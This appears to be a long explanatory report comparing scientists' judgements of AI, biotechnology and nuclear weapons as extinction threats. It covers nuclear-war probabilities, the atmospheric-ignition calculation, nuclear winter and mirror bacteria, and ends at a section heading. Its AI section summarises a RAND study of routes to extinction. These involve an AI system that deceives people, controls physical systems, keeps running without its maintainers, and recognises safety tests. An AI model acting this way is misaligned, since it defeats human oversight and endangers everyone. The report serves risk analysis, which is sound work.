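# How scientists have ranked AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as threats to human survival

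## What is being compared, and how to put the statements on one scale

Since 1945, scientists have warned that technologies from their own fields could wreck civilisation or end the human species. Physicists first warned about nuclear weapons, and later biologists warned about engineered organisms and computer scientists about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these scientists also said which danger they feared most. Some fear AI far more than the other two, while others think nuclear war is the most pressing threat by a wide margin. Many researchers in all three fields doubt that their technology could kill everyone.

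The scientists' statements take very different forms. One physicist gives a yearly chance of war, a group of biologists calls for a halt to one line of research, and a computer scientist answers a survey question about "extremely bad" outcomes. These statements measure different things, so if they are put side by side as a ranking, the gaps between them may come from the wording alone.

### Three sizes of disaster

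Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. The main forecasting study on the subject, a 2022 tournament, defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

A global catastrophe is a disaster short of extinction, but each study sets its own threshold for how severe it must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review of the possible causes, gives two thresholds. One includes any disaster that kills at least 10 million people or does at least 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the other requires the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Two researchers who agree about the next pandemic could therefore report very different chances of "catastrophe" if they use different thresholds.

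Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity cannot recover. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Some futures in which people survive also seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small remnant at subsistence level forever, or a worldwide tyranny that no one can ever remove. She therefore considers definitions that include any event about as bad as premature extinction.

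Greaves also notes that if an event qualifies only when its damage turns out to be permanent, nobody living through it can be sure that it qualifies. A new world dictatorship, for example, might last forever or fall in thirty years.

The choice of definition affects how the technologies compare. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI system that took permanent control of the world's affairs would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Someone who switches from estimating the risk of extinction to estimating existential risk is therefore likely to raise the figure for AI, perhaps by a lot, and may have less reason to raise the figure for a pathogen.

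The vocabulary is also recent. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, trace "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the wide use of "global catastrophic risk" to a 2008 book. Scientists writing before then spoke of the end of mankind or of civilisation, and readers now have to decide which of the three sizes they meant. Newer texts can be just as imprecise. The Nobel laureates who signed the 2024 Mainau Declaration on nuclear weapons warned of the end of human civilisation "as we know it", which could mean a permanent collapse or a terrible century followed by recovery.

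### How each technology might threaten survival

Nuclear weapons kill directly by blast, fire and radiation, but the main way they could cause a worldwide disaster is nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with any other threat. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself* recalls, and some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb were warning the public before the end of the year.

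An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism that humans have altered or designed. To threaten human survival, it would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural disease doing so by itself. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, are a separate worry because immune systems and predators might fail to stop them. Biologists' collective warnings date from the 1970s, when researchers who had learned to splice DNA between species asked their colleagues to hold off from certain experiments. They were more worried about laboratory accidents and new infections than about human extinction.

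Loss of control is the AI scenario that leads most directly to extinction. It starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. If the system were also a superintelligence, far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, it might treat human oversight as an obstacle and change the world in ways that people could not survive, without any hostility towards them. Alan Turing spoke of machines taking control in the early 1950s. The idea then stayed at the edge of computer science for decades before drawing wide attention again from 2014, the year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published.

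The three categories overlap. AI might speed up the design of pathogens or push a military crisis towards war, and ÓhÉigeartaigh lists both among the ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed billions, one forecaster would count the deaths under biotechnology and another under AI. Most estimates do not include a rule for assigning such deaths, and the choice of rule can change how the three threats rank.

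### What must match before two statements can be compared

In 2020 the researcher Michael Aird collected published estimates of existential risk in a public spreadsheet and converted them to yearly and hundred-year figures where he could. Aird (2020) warned users that most entries under the same heading do not estimate exactly the same thing. His entries illustrate the ways estimates can differ, of which six matter most.

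1. The outcome named. In the 2022 tournament the median domain expert, a person chosen for knowledge of one of the threats, gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 9% and 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups stood about a factor of two apart on catastrophe and a factor of six apart on extinction, so how much they disagreed depends on which outcome a reader picks.

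2. The time span. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that the risk of extinction over the next five centuries might be 30%. Willard Wells, in 2009, put it at 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Leslie's number looks vastly gloomier. Yet on Aird's conversion Leslie's estimate comes to about 7% a century and Wells's to about 30%, so that Wells was the more pessimistic of the two by a factor of four.

3. Whether the estimate is conditional. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, such as extinction given a nuclear war. Aird keeps such estimates on a separate sheet, and for good reason: "a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill us" and "a 10% chance that AI will kill us this century" sound alike, but the first becomes the second only if superintelligence is certain to arrive in time.

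4. Whether the statement is a probability, a ranking or a call for priority. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory who puts that risk at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two can both sign in good faith. The sentence contains no number and does not place any of the three dangers above the others.

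5. The speaker's field. Knowledge of a technology is not the same as knowledge of how people will use it. A nuclear physicist can work out what a warhead does to a city, but has no special training in whether a president will order its launch. Nor can one assume that scientists in a field think much about its dangers: the physicist David Gross says that when he asks young physicists for their five greatest worries, they mostly begin with the climate and never mention nuclear war.

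6. How the view was obtained. Some figures come from a model, others from a survey with a known response rate, others from a remark in an interview. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, asked in 2019 how far a failure to align AI reduces the value of the future, answered about 10% and added that it was "kind of a random number". Aird also warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures, so ten similar numbers may amount to much less than ten independent opinions.

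The first of these features causes the most trouble, because authors and journalists switch between outcomes within a single paragraph. Even careful collections of estimates can mix outcomes up. In 2016, Fergus Simpson wrote of a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% a year. A review that predates Aird's collection appears to have counted this figure as a risk of extinction. Aird lists it among estimates of total risk and flags the discrepancy in a note.

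### A worked example: nuclear war at 2% a year

On 1 July 2026, three Nobel laureates spoke about nuclear war at a gathering of prizewinners and young scientists in Lindau, Germany. One of them was Gross, who shared the 2004 prize in physics. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he put the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year, twice its level at the end of the twentieth century, and concluded that the "half-life" of civilisation is 34 years.

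Gross's 2% is a judgement based on an earlier one. Konsevych (2026) reports in *The world needs you* that Gross, speaking at Lindau, started from a figure of about 1% a year attributed to William Perry, a former US defence secretary. He doubled it because he thinks conditions have become much worse: the main arms-control treaties have lapsed, Russia is fighting a major war in Europe, and China is building up its arsenal to match those of the US and Russia. He also argues that deterrence, which worked imperfectly between two powers, has no stable outcome among three, let alone nine. These are reasons to think the risk has risen, but they don't show that it doubled rather than rising by a factor of 1.2 or five. In an interview with Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, Gross called the figure "crude" and not rigorous, and said he would like to have a solid one. At Lindau,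 he said the half-life might be shorter or longer than 34 years.

The arithmetic that turns 2% into 34 years is exact, given two assumptions: that the annual risk, written *p*, stays the same every year, and that a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The half-life is the number of years at which that chance has fallen to one half:

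(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year this gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 = −0.6931 / −0.0202 = 34.3 years. Physicists use the same formula for radioactive atoms, and Gross takes the word from there.

The chance of a war by a given date follows from the same reasoning. From 2026 to 2100 is 74 years, and the chance of avoiding war throughout is 0.98^74, or about 22%. The chance of at least one war is therefore 1 − 0.98^74, about 78%. (Multiplying 74 by 2% would give 148%, which cannot be a probability. It is the average number of wars to expect over the period, and some of the possible futures contain more than one.)

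At the older figure of 1% a year, the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 69 years. The chance of a war by 2100 is 1 − 0.99^74, or about 52%. The last row below uses 0.1%, which Gross told Scientific American he could regard as acceptable for the time being (*Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*).

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Half-life | Average wait for a war | Chance of at least one war by 2100 |
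|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 50 years | 78% |
| 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 52% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1,000 years | 7% |

The third column is there because Gross has sometimes confused it with the second. In his spring 2026 interviews, he spoke of a "mean" or "expected" lifetime of about 35 years. That is roughly the median wait, the point that half of the possible futures reach without a war. The mean is 50 years because a minority of very long waits raises it.

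Gross himself says the annual risk doubled within about thirty years, so it can change, and he campaigns to bring it back down. As an illustration, if the risk stayed at 2% a year for ten years and then dropped to 0.1%, the chance of a war by 2100 would be 23% instead of 78%. A half-life describes what happens if the risk stays the same, and Gross uses it to urge people to reduce that risk.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only a weak check on estimates of the annual risk. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would have been about 45%. At 2% a year, it would have been about 20%. These chances are too high to rule out either rate, and much lower rates also fit the record.

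### From a war to the end of humanity

Every percentage so far has been the chance of a nuclear war. Converting that into the chance that civilisation ends requires a further assumption about what such a war would do, and the reporting on Gross shows how easily that assumption is left out.

In his April interview with Scientific American, Gross applied the figure to the lifetime of the interviewer's children. He acknowledged that this assumes a nuclear war would kill them, which he called a "pretty safe assumption". In the same interview, however, he spoke of a "small" nuclear war that would kill a few hundred million people, or around one person in twenty. If the 2% includes wars of that size, most people alive would survive some of the wars he is counting. By July the figure had become the half-life of civilisation. In a March lecture at a physics conference in Erlangen, he had gone further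 and spoken of the half-life of "humanity". Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* explained the remark as a 50% chance that the human species will be extinct in a little over three decades.

The same number has thus been used to describe the risk of a war, the death of a particular person, the fall of civilisation and human extinction. Only the risk of war follows from the 2%. The other risks also depend on how likely each outcome is if war occurs, and Gross has not given that probability for extinction.

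Suppose that one nuclear war in a hundred caused extinction, a figure made up for illustration. With a 2% annual risk of war, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 78% × 1/100, or about 0.8%. With a 1% annual risk, it would be about 0.5%. These results count only the first war. If the survivors rearmed and faced the same 2% risk, the chance of an extinction-causing war would be 0.02% each year, or about 1.5% by 2100. All three results are at least fifty times smaller than the 78% chance of a nuclear war.

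The estimate depends more on the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction than on the annual risk of war. Doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2%, a change Gross emphasizes, raises the chance of a war by 2100 by about half. Lowering the chance that a war causes extinction from one in ten to one in a thousand cuts the risk of extinction from a first war by 2100 a hundredfold. People who disagree about whether nuclear weapons could end humanity may therefore agree about the odds of war. They largely disagree about how much soot a war would produce, how far harvests would fall and whether survivors could recover, and a physicist's impression of international tensions is little help in settling those questions.

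For the same reason, two very different estimates may not conflict. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, converts its participants' forecasts into yearly risks. Leaving out those who answered zero, the median for extinction through nuclear weapons is about 0.0013% a year, or about 0.1% by 2100. Gross's 2% a year for nuclear war is some 1,600 times higher, but a person could accept both numbers by believing that about one nuclear war in 1,600 would kill everyone. The forecasters disagreed far more clearly with one another, as one in twenty of them put the yearly risk of extinction above 0.05%, roughly forty times the median.

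Gross's warning is still serious, because a 78% chance of nuclear war within a lifetime would justify everything he recommends even if humanity survived the war. But his figure can't be compared directly with a computer scientist's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A reader who compares them will conclude that nuclear war is the greatest threat to survival, based on a number that doesn't measure survival.

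### The kinds of evidence

This report starts with calculations, because they bear on whether a technology could kill everyone, whatever the people who study it think. It then covers the writings of individual scientists who compared the three threats, and the long dispute among computer scientists over AI. Next it turns to joint declarations and the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how near it believes the world is to disaster. After that it covers surveys, and forecasting tournaments, whose participants estimate the probability of specific outcomes by specific dates. It ends with what scientists did, or stopped doing, about the dangers they had named.

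## Calculations of whether each technology could end humanity

Scientists have tried a few times to use physics or biology to determine whether a technology could kill everyone. The earliest attempt, by physicists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, came closest to a definite answer because it concerned a single explosion in a familiar gas. Later work on nuclear winter, mirror bacteria and AI relies much more on quantities that nobody has measured.

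### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues on the American bomb project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air. Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for it to react too, the fire would spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

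In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave their reasons for doubting that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Several bombs had already exploded by then, but the physicists were also considering much larger hydrogen bombs.

Their argument is an energy balance. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gains come from reactions between nitrogen nuclei. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei in the hot gas. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes and does nothing to keep the fire going. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

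safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

If the ratio stays above 1 at every temperature, any fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought could help to sustain the fire, and that all of this energy stays where it is produced. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than a hundred billion degrees.

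Heating a small pocket of air would not be enough, because its energy would drain into the surroundings too quickly. The authors estimated that the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on each side. In a region that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy. The authors expected this effect to start putting out the fire within about a hundred metres.

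The report ends by calling it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but it describes further work as highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. It adds that even a fire that burned out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

They gave no probability. The "three in a million" figure that people still cite comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities because it was impossible. In a 1991 interview quoted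 by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he said that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

Bethe has the stronger argument, with one reservation. If the physics is right, a safety factor of 1.6 means that the reaction dies out every time, so a small probability like Compton's makes sense only as the chance that the physics is wrong. Weapons scientists did sometimes miss a reaction. In 1954 they expected about 6 megatons from the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave. That error, a factor of 2.5, is larger than the narrowest margin in the ignition report, although the report, unlike the Bravo forecast, deliberately exaggerated the danger.

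Reines (1947), at the same laboratory, later estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the whole world's air. Since then, scientists asking whether nuclear weapons could end humanity have mostly studied the combined effects of many bombs.

### Nuclear winter: from burning cities to failed harvests

The argument for nuclear winter is that warheads would set cities on fire, and the burning buildings would give off black soot. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can stay there for years. It would block sunlight, cooling the land below and reducing rainfall, and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

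Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first full calculation of how nuclear war would affect the climate in *Science* in December 1983. They found that after a war of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, and that as little as 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of frost. In the same issue, Paul Ehrlich and nineteen co-authors, including Sagan, wrote that the effects of the cold and darkness on living things might shrink the human population to prehistoric levels or below, and that they could not rule out human extinction.

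Ehrlich's group imagined scattered survivors, short of food and exposed to radiation, failing to rebuild their numbers and dying out over decades or centuries. The group did not calculate the chance of extinction. Climate models cannot show whether the survivors would die out, because that depends on how small groups of people cope.

Other scientists soon disputed the climate calculation. Turco and Sagan's group had used a model that treats the atmosphere as a single average column of air, so it could not show how winds would carry warmth from the oceans to the land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included this effect and let rain wash out some of the smoke. In "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1986), they reported a much milder cooling, soon nicknamed "nuclear autumn", and judged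 the apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 to have a vanishingly low probability. They disagreed with Ehrlich about extinction, but still thought that famine could kill more people than the explosions.

Since then, better models have produced results closer to the severe original estimates. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* lists a 2019 study in which Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated the 1983 war scenario again, using two modern climate models. Both produced freezing summer temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere. In these models, sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further and stay aloft for years.

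Lili Xia and colleagues then extended the calculation to the food supply in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They put six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into models of climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people the remaining calories could support. Assuming that international trade in food would stop, they concluded that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Either death toll would be a global catastrophe by any threshold in use, but even the higher one would leave more than a billion people alive. Farming would suffer less in some southern countries, such as Australia.

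All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In simplified form:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

If each of these five factors could be half or double its assumed value, the result could be 32 times too high or too low. Climate models take the amount of soot as an input, so agreement between two models on the cooling from 150 million tonnes doesn't show whether a war would produce that much.

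Researchers disagree most sharply about how much soot from a nuclear war would rise high enough to cool the world. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would reach that height to cause much cooling. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and another climate scientist replied that the Los Alamos group had modelled an area with too little in it to burn, so the dispute is as much about suburbs and building materials as about climate.

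The US Congress ordered a new review in 2021, but the review did not end the dispute. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) examines each step from detonation to food supply, but it includes no new modeling, excludes radioactive fallout, and does not estimate the effects of any particular war.

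The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. Some had also assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely to fire about half. It proposed four scenarios for future work, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It found large gaps in what researchers know about fire. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts new ones. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. Uncertainty grows with each step of the calculation, and the committee judged it especially large in the first step, the fires, and the last, how societies would respond.

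At the study's launch, the National Academies asked researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. But gaps in knowledge mean the damage could be either smaller or larger than expected, and the National Academies committee also described ways it could be worse than many expect, including ice and snow feedbacks that might prolong the cold long after the smoke had gone. The committee did not estimate a death toll or take a view on human extinction.

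Ehrlich and colleagues would not rule out human extinction from nuclear war, Thompson and Schneider considered it extremely unlikely, and Xia and colleagues estimated deaths in the billions. Forty years of modelling have made the case for mass starvation much more detailed but have done little to show how it would lead to extinction.

### Mirror bacteria: an argument from ordinary biology

Many of the molecules in living cells can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned about them in 2024 estimated that the ability to do so was at least ten years away.

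The warning about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. According to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), it had 38 authors in nine countries, including immunologists, ecologists, plant pathologists and a few researchers who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. They concluded that nobody should make such organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe.

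According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Biologists paid little attention while scientists seemed far from being able to make such organisms. In 2023 and 2024, a group around the microbiologist David Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak asked specialists to find a flaw in the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence, and Relman had hoped that someone would find one.

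The argument turns on a simple condition. A population of bacteria grows when its cells divide faster than they die:

growth rate = division rate − death rate

The scientists who issued the warning accept that mirror bacteria might divide slowly in nature, but they argue that the death rate would be low enough for the population to grow anyway.

How fast mirror bacteria divide depends on their food. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that many of the scientists behind the warning at first doubted the bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, because ordinary food has the wrong handedness. They changed their minds after looking at nutrients that have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* gives carbon dioxide and fatty acids as examples. Some of these nutrients are present inside the bodies of animals and people.

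Immunity and predation affect the death rate. The immune system detects bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, and mirror molecules might not fit. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) explains that a mirror bacterium would not need the special traits that make ordinary germs dangerous. If nothing stopped it, it could multiply in the blood until it caused something like sepsis. Ornes writes that the immunologist Timothy Hand was unconcerned at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He became worried when he considered that cells have to detect an invader before antibody production starts.

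Outside the body, viruses and single-celled predators kill huge numbers of bacteria, and they too recognise their targets largely by molecular shape. Szostak told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was completely certain mirror bacteria would resist normal bacterial viruses.

The final step in the argument is how mirror bacteria would spread. An ordinary epidemic can die out when too few people remain to pass on the infection, but mirror bacteria living in soil and water would need no human hosts. Animals and people could also carry them between regions, and survivors of one infection would be exposed again whenever they went outdoors. The warning therefore goes further than most accounts of engineered pathogens, which lack a good explanation of how a disease would reach the last scattered communities.

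Some scientists who have warned about mirror life make stronger claims about human extinction in interviews than in their published statements, which describe extraordinary dangers and a serious threat to humans. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes the technical report on extinctions of "vulnerable plant and animal species". But Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped to start the discussion, told Ornes that nobody had seriously weakened the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything.

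Other scientists dispute several of the steps. David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, although he found the longer technical report more reasoned. According to AAI, he wanted more on how the immune system might respond, how much it takes for a microbe to cause disease, and the many existing drugs that might work. The technical report acknowledges that some defences, including part of the complement system (proteins in the blood that attack microbes), depend less on handedness.

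Uzoigwe, in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, argues that mirror organisms would suffer "almost insuperable disadvantages". He points out that whatever they used to attack a host would also be reversed and might not work on normal tissue. This is a fair objection to the idea of a mirror version of plague, but it has less force against the researchers who issued the warning, because they expect harm from unchecked growth.

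Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a newer modelling study that challenges the argument about food. The study concludes that a small population released into nature would struggle without a steady supply of mirror nutrients or a new way to feed. Critics answer that it may underestimate the risk. If the food estimates are right, the organisms could divide more slowly than they die, even at a very low death rate, and the population would disappear without predators or immune systems killing any of it. The food limit seems the most promising place to look for a decisive objection.

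Later reviews have not settled the disagreement. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a September 2025 workshop, reports that speakers said significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. They did not know how quickly the immune system would respond to mirror cells, whether predators would eat the cells, or whether the cells could survive in the wild. According to a workshop slide, the proposed hazards rest mostly on the suppositions that mirror cells would have few predators and that the immune system would recognize them poorly.

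By contrast, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treated the danger as reason enough to act. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) works out how to stop anyone from making a mirror organism. It starts from the experts' warning, so it adds no independent evidence that the warning is correct. Nor does the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which now mentions mirror life in its Doomsday Clock statement.

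Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He also said that risk assessment was very difficult because so much was unknown. That difficulty applies to his own ranking as well as to Esvelt's fears.

### AI: testing the routes

Computer scientists have no calculation comparable to the energy balance or the soot estimate. The closest is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. The work was mainly expert analysis of scenarios, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) refers to simulations.

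Vermeer's group examined three ways an AI system might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and deliberate changes to the climate. For each, they asked whether it could physically kill everyone, regardless of who or what directed it. They could then draw on physics, biology and climate science, and postpone the question of an AI system's goals.

The researchers judged that nuclear war was very unlikely to cause human extinction. They expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and cold even if an AI system set off every warhead. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of research on nuclear winter.

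Pathogens worried the group more, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* also reports, but they too would need an extremely high death rate to cause extinction. A disease that infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, the threshold used in the 2022 forecasting tournament, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. People on remote islands, on ships or in sealed shelters might never catch it. The group therefore thought an AI system would probably have to hunt down the survivors or prevent them from recovering.

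They did not expect ordinary global warming to cause extinction. They took more seriously the possibility that an AI system might arrange for enormous quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases to be manufactured, until the whole Earth was uninhabitable.

They concluded that in every scenario an AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers were gone. They presented these as things to watch for. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were, at least to him, more tangible concerns than AI doom.

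The report's findings are narrower than headlines about it suggest. It considers only extinction, not a permanent loss of control in which people survive, and only methods that human experts can already describe. Critics reply that a system far more intelligent than its designers might find other methods, or combine several disasters that people could survive individually. Defenders can fairly ask critics to name such a method, but failing to name one is weak evidence that none exists, because the worry is about a system that could plan better than any human.

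The requirement that AI must aim at extinction is also open to dispute, since in the misalignment scenario people die as a side effect of some other goal. The computer scientists mainly disagree about whether AI systems will act on goals of their own in this way, and RAND's analysis of physical routes to extinction cannot settle that question.

AI lacks a physical model because a system trying to get around human defences would choose its actions in response to them. The outcome would depend on its abilities, its goals and the mistakes of the people opposing it, whereas nitrogen and soot behave the same way whatever scientists predict about them. No known law links the computing power used to train a system to the number of people it could kill. AI systems also keep changing, and next year's may have abilities that this year's lack.

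Researchers mostly use a chain of conditions instead of a model. They suppose that people build AI systems more capable than themselves, that some of these systems pursue goals nobody intended, that the systems gain power, and that humans fail to take it back. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Two people who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach very different totals. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 50% give 1.6%.

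Breaking the problem into steps shows where two people disagree. But the steps come from one author's idea of how events might unfold. Another author might add a step, which lowers the estimate, or notice another path to the same disaster, which raises it. Physicists, by contrast, can measure most of the terms in the soot equation.

### What the calculations rest on

| Subject | Strongest claim about human extinction | Main assumption | What researchers can test |
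|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the air | A single bomb cannot cause it | No important reaction or process is missing | How nitrogen nuclei react; what nuclear tests do to the air |
| Nuclear winter | Ehrlich and colleagues could not exclude it | Enough soot reaches the stratosphere, and survivors fail to recover | How cities burn; how smoke rises; how crops respond to cold |
| Mirror bacteria | Some of the scientists fear it | The bacteria find food and escape both immunity and predators | How immune cells respond to mirror molecules; which nutrients are available |
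| AI | Vermeer and colleagues could not rule it out, but thought it very hard to achieve | Human experts have considered the routes that matter | What AI systems can do, and how they behave in trials |

The ignition calculation has the best experimental support. Physicists could measure the reactions that Konopinski and his colleagues had only assumed, and none of the hundreds of later explosions in the atmosphere ignited it, though some were thousands of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

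The theory of nuclear winter can be partly tested. Schiff cites satellite observations of smoke from the 2017 Canadian forest fires, which show it heating up in the sun and rising through the stratosphere by itself. Those observations support one step of the argument, but forests contain different fuel from cities, and nobody can test what would happen if a hundred cities burned at once or whether the survivors would recover.

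Making mirror bacteria to measure their danger would create that danger, but scientists can study separate parts instead. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that cellular enzymes quickly break down natural molecules but not their mirror versions. Speakers at the National Academies workshop discussed testing agreed-upon mirror components in animals or lab-grown tissue. Such studies could considerably weaken the case for alarm, for instance by showing a strong immune response, but they would not prove that a whole organism would be harmless.

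Researchers can test an AI system's skills and watch for deception or resistance to being shut down. A reassuring result applies to the system and conditions they tested. It is weaker evidence about a more capable successor, especially one that can recognise a test.

The calculations also differ in how firmly they rule out extinction. Konopinski and his colleagues chose assumptions that made ignition easier and still found that the fire would go out, so their negative answer is strong. Ehrlich's group could not exclude extinction, and the specialists whom Relman consulted could not refute the mirror-life hypothesis, but neither result shows that these outcomes are likely. Vermeer's group looked for a clear path from AI to extinction and found only very difficult ones, which is reassuring to the extent that one trusts human experts to have thought of any easier ones.

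## Scientists who weighed the three threats against each other

Physicists and biologists have not established which technology could end humanity, so ranking the three requires judgement. Most scientists have warned only about the technology they knew best. The few who compared several disagree, largely because they judged danger by different criteria. Some focused on how many people could misuse a technology. Others cared more about whether it copies itself, or whether it could outwit the people trying to stop it.

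### Von Neumann: effects as large as the Earth

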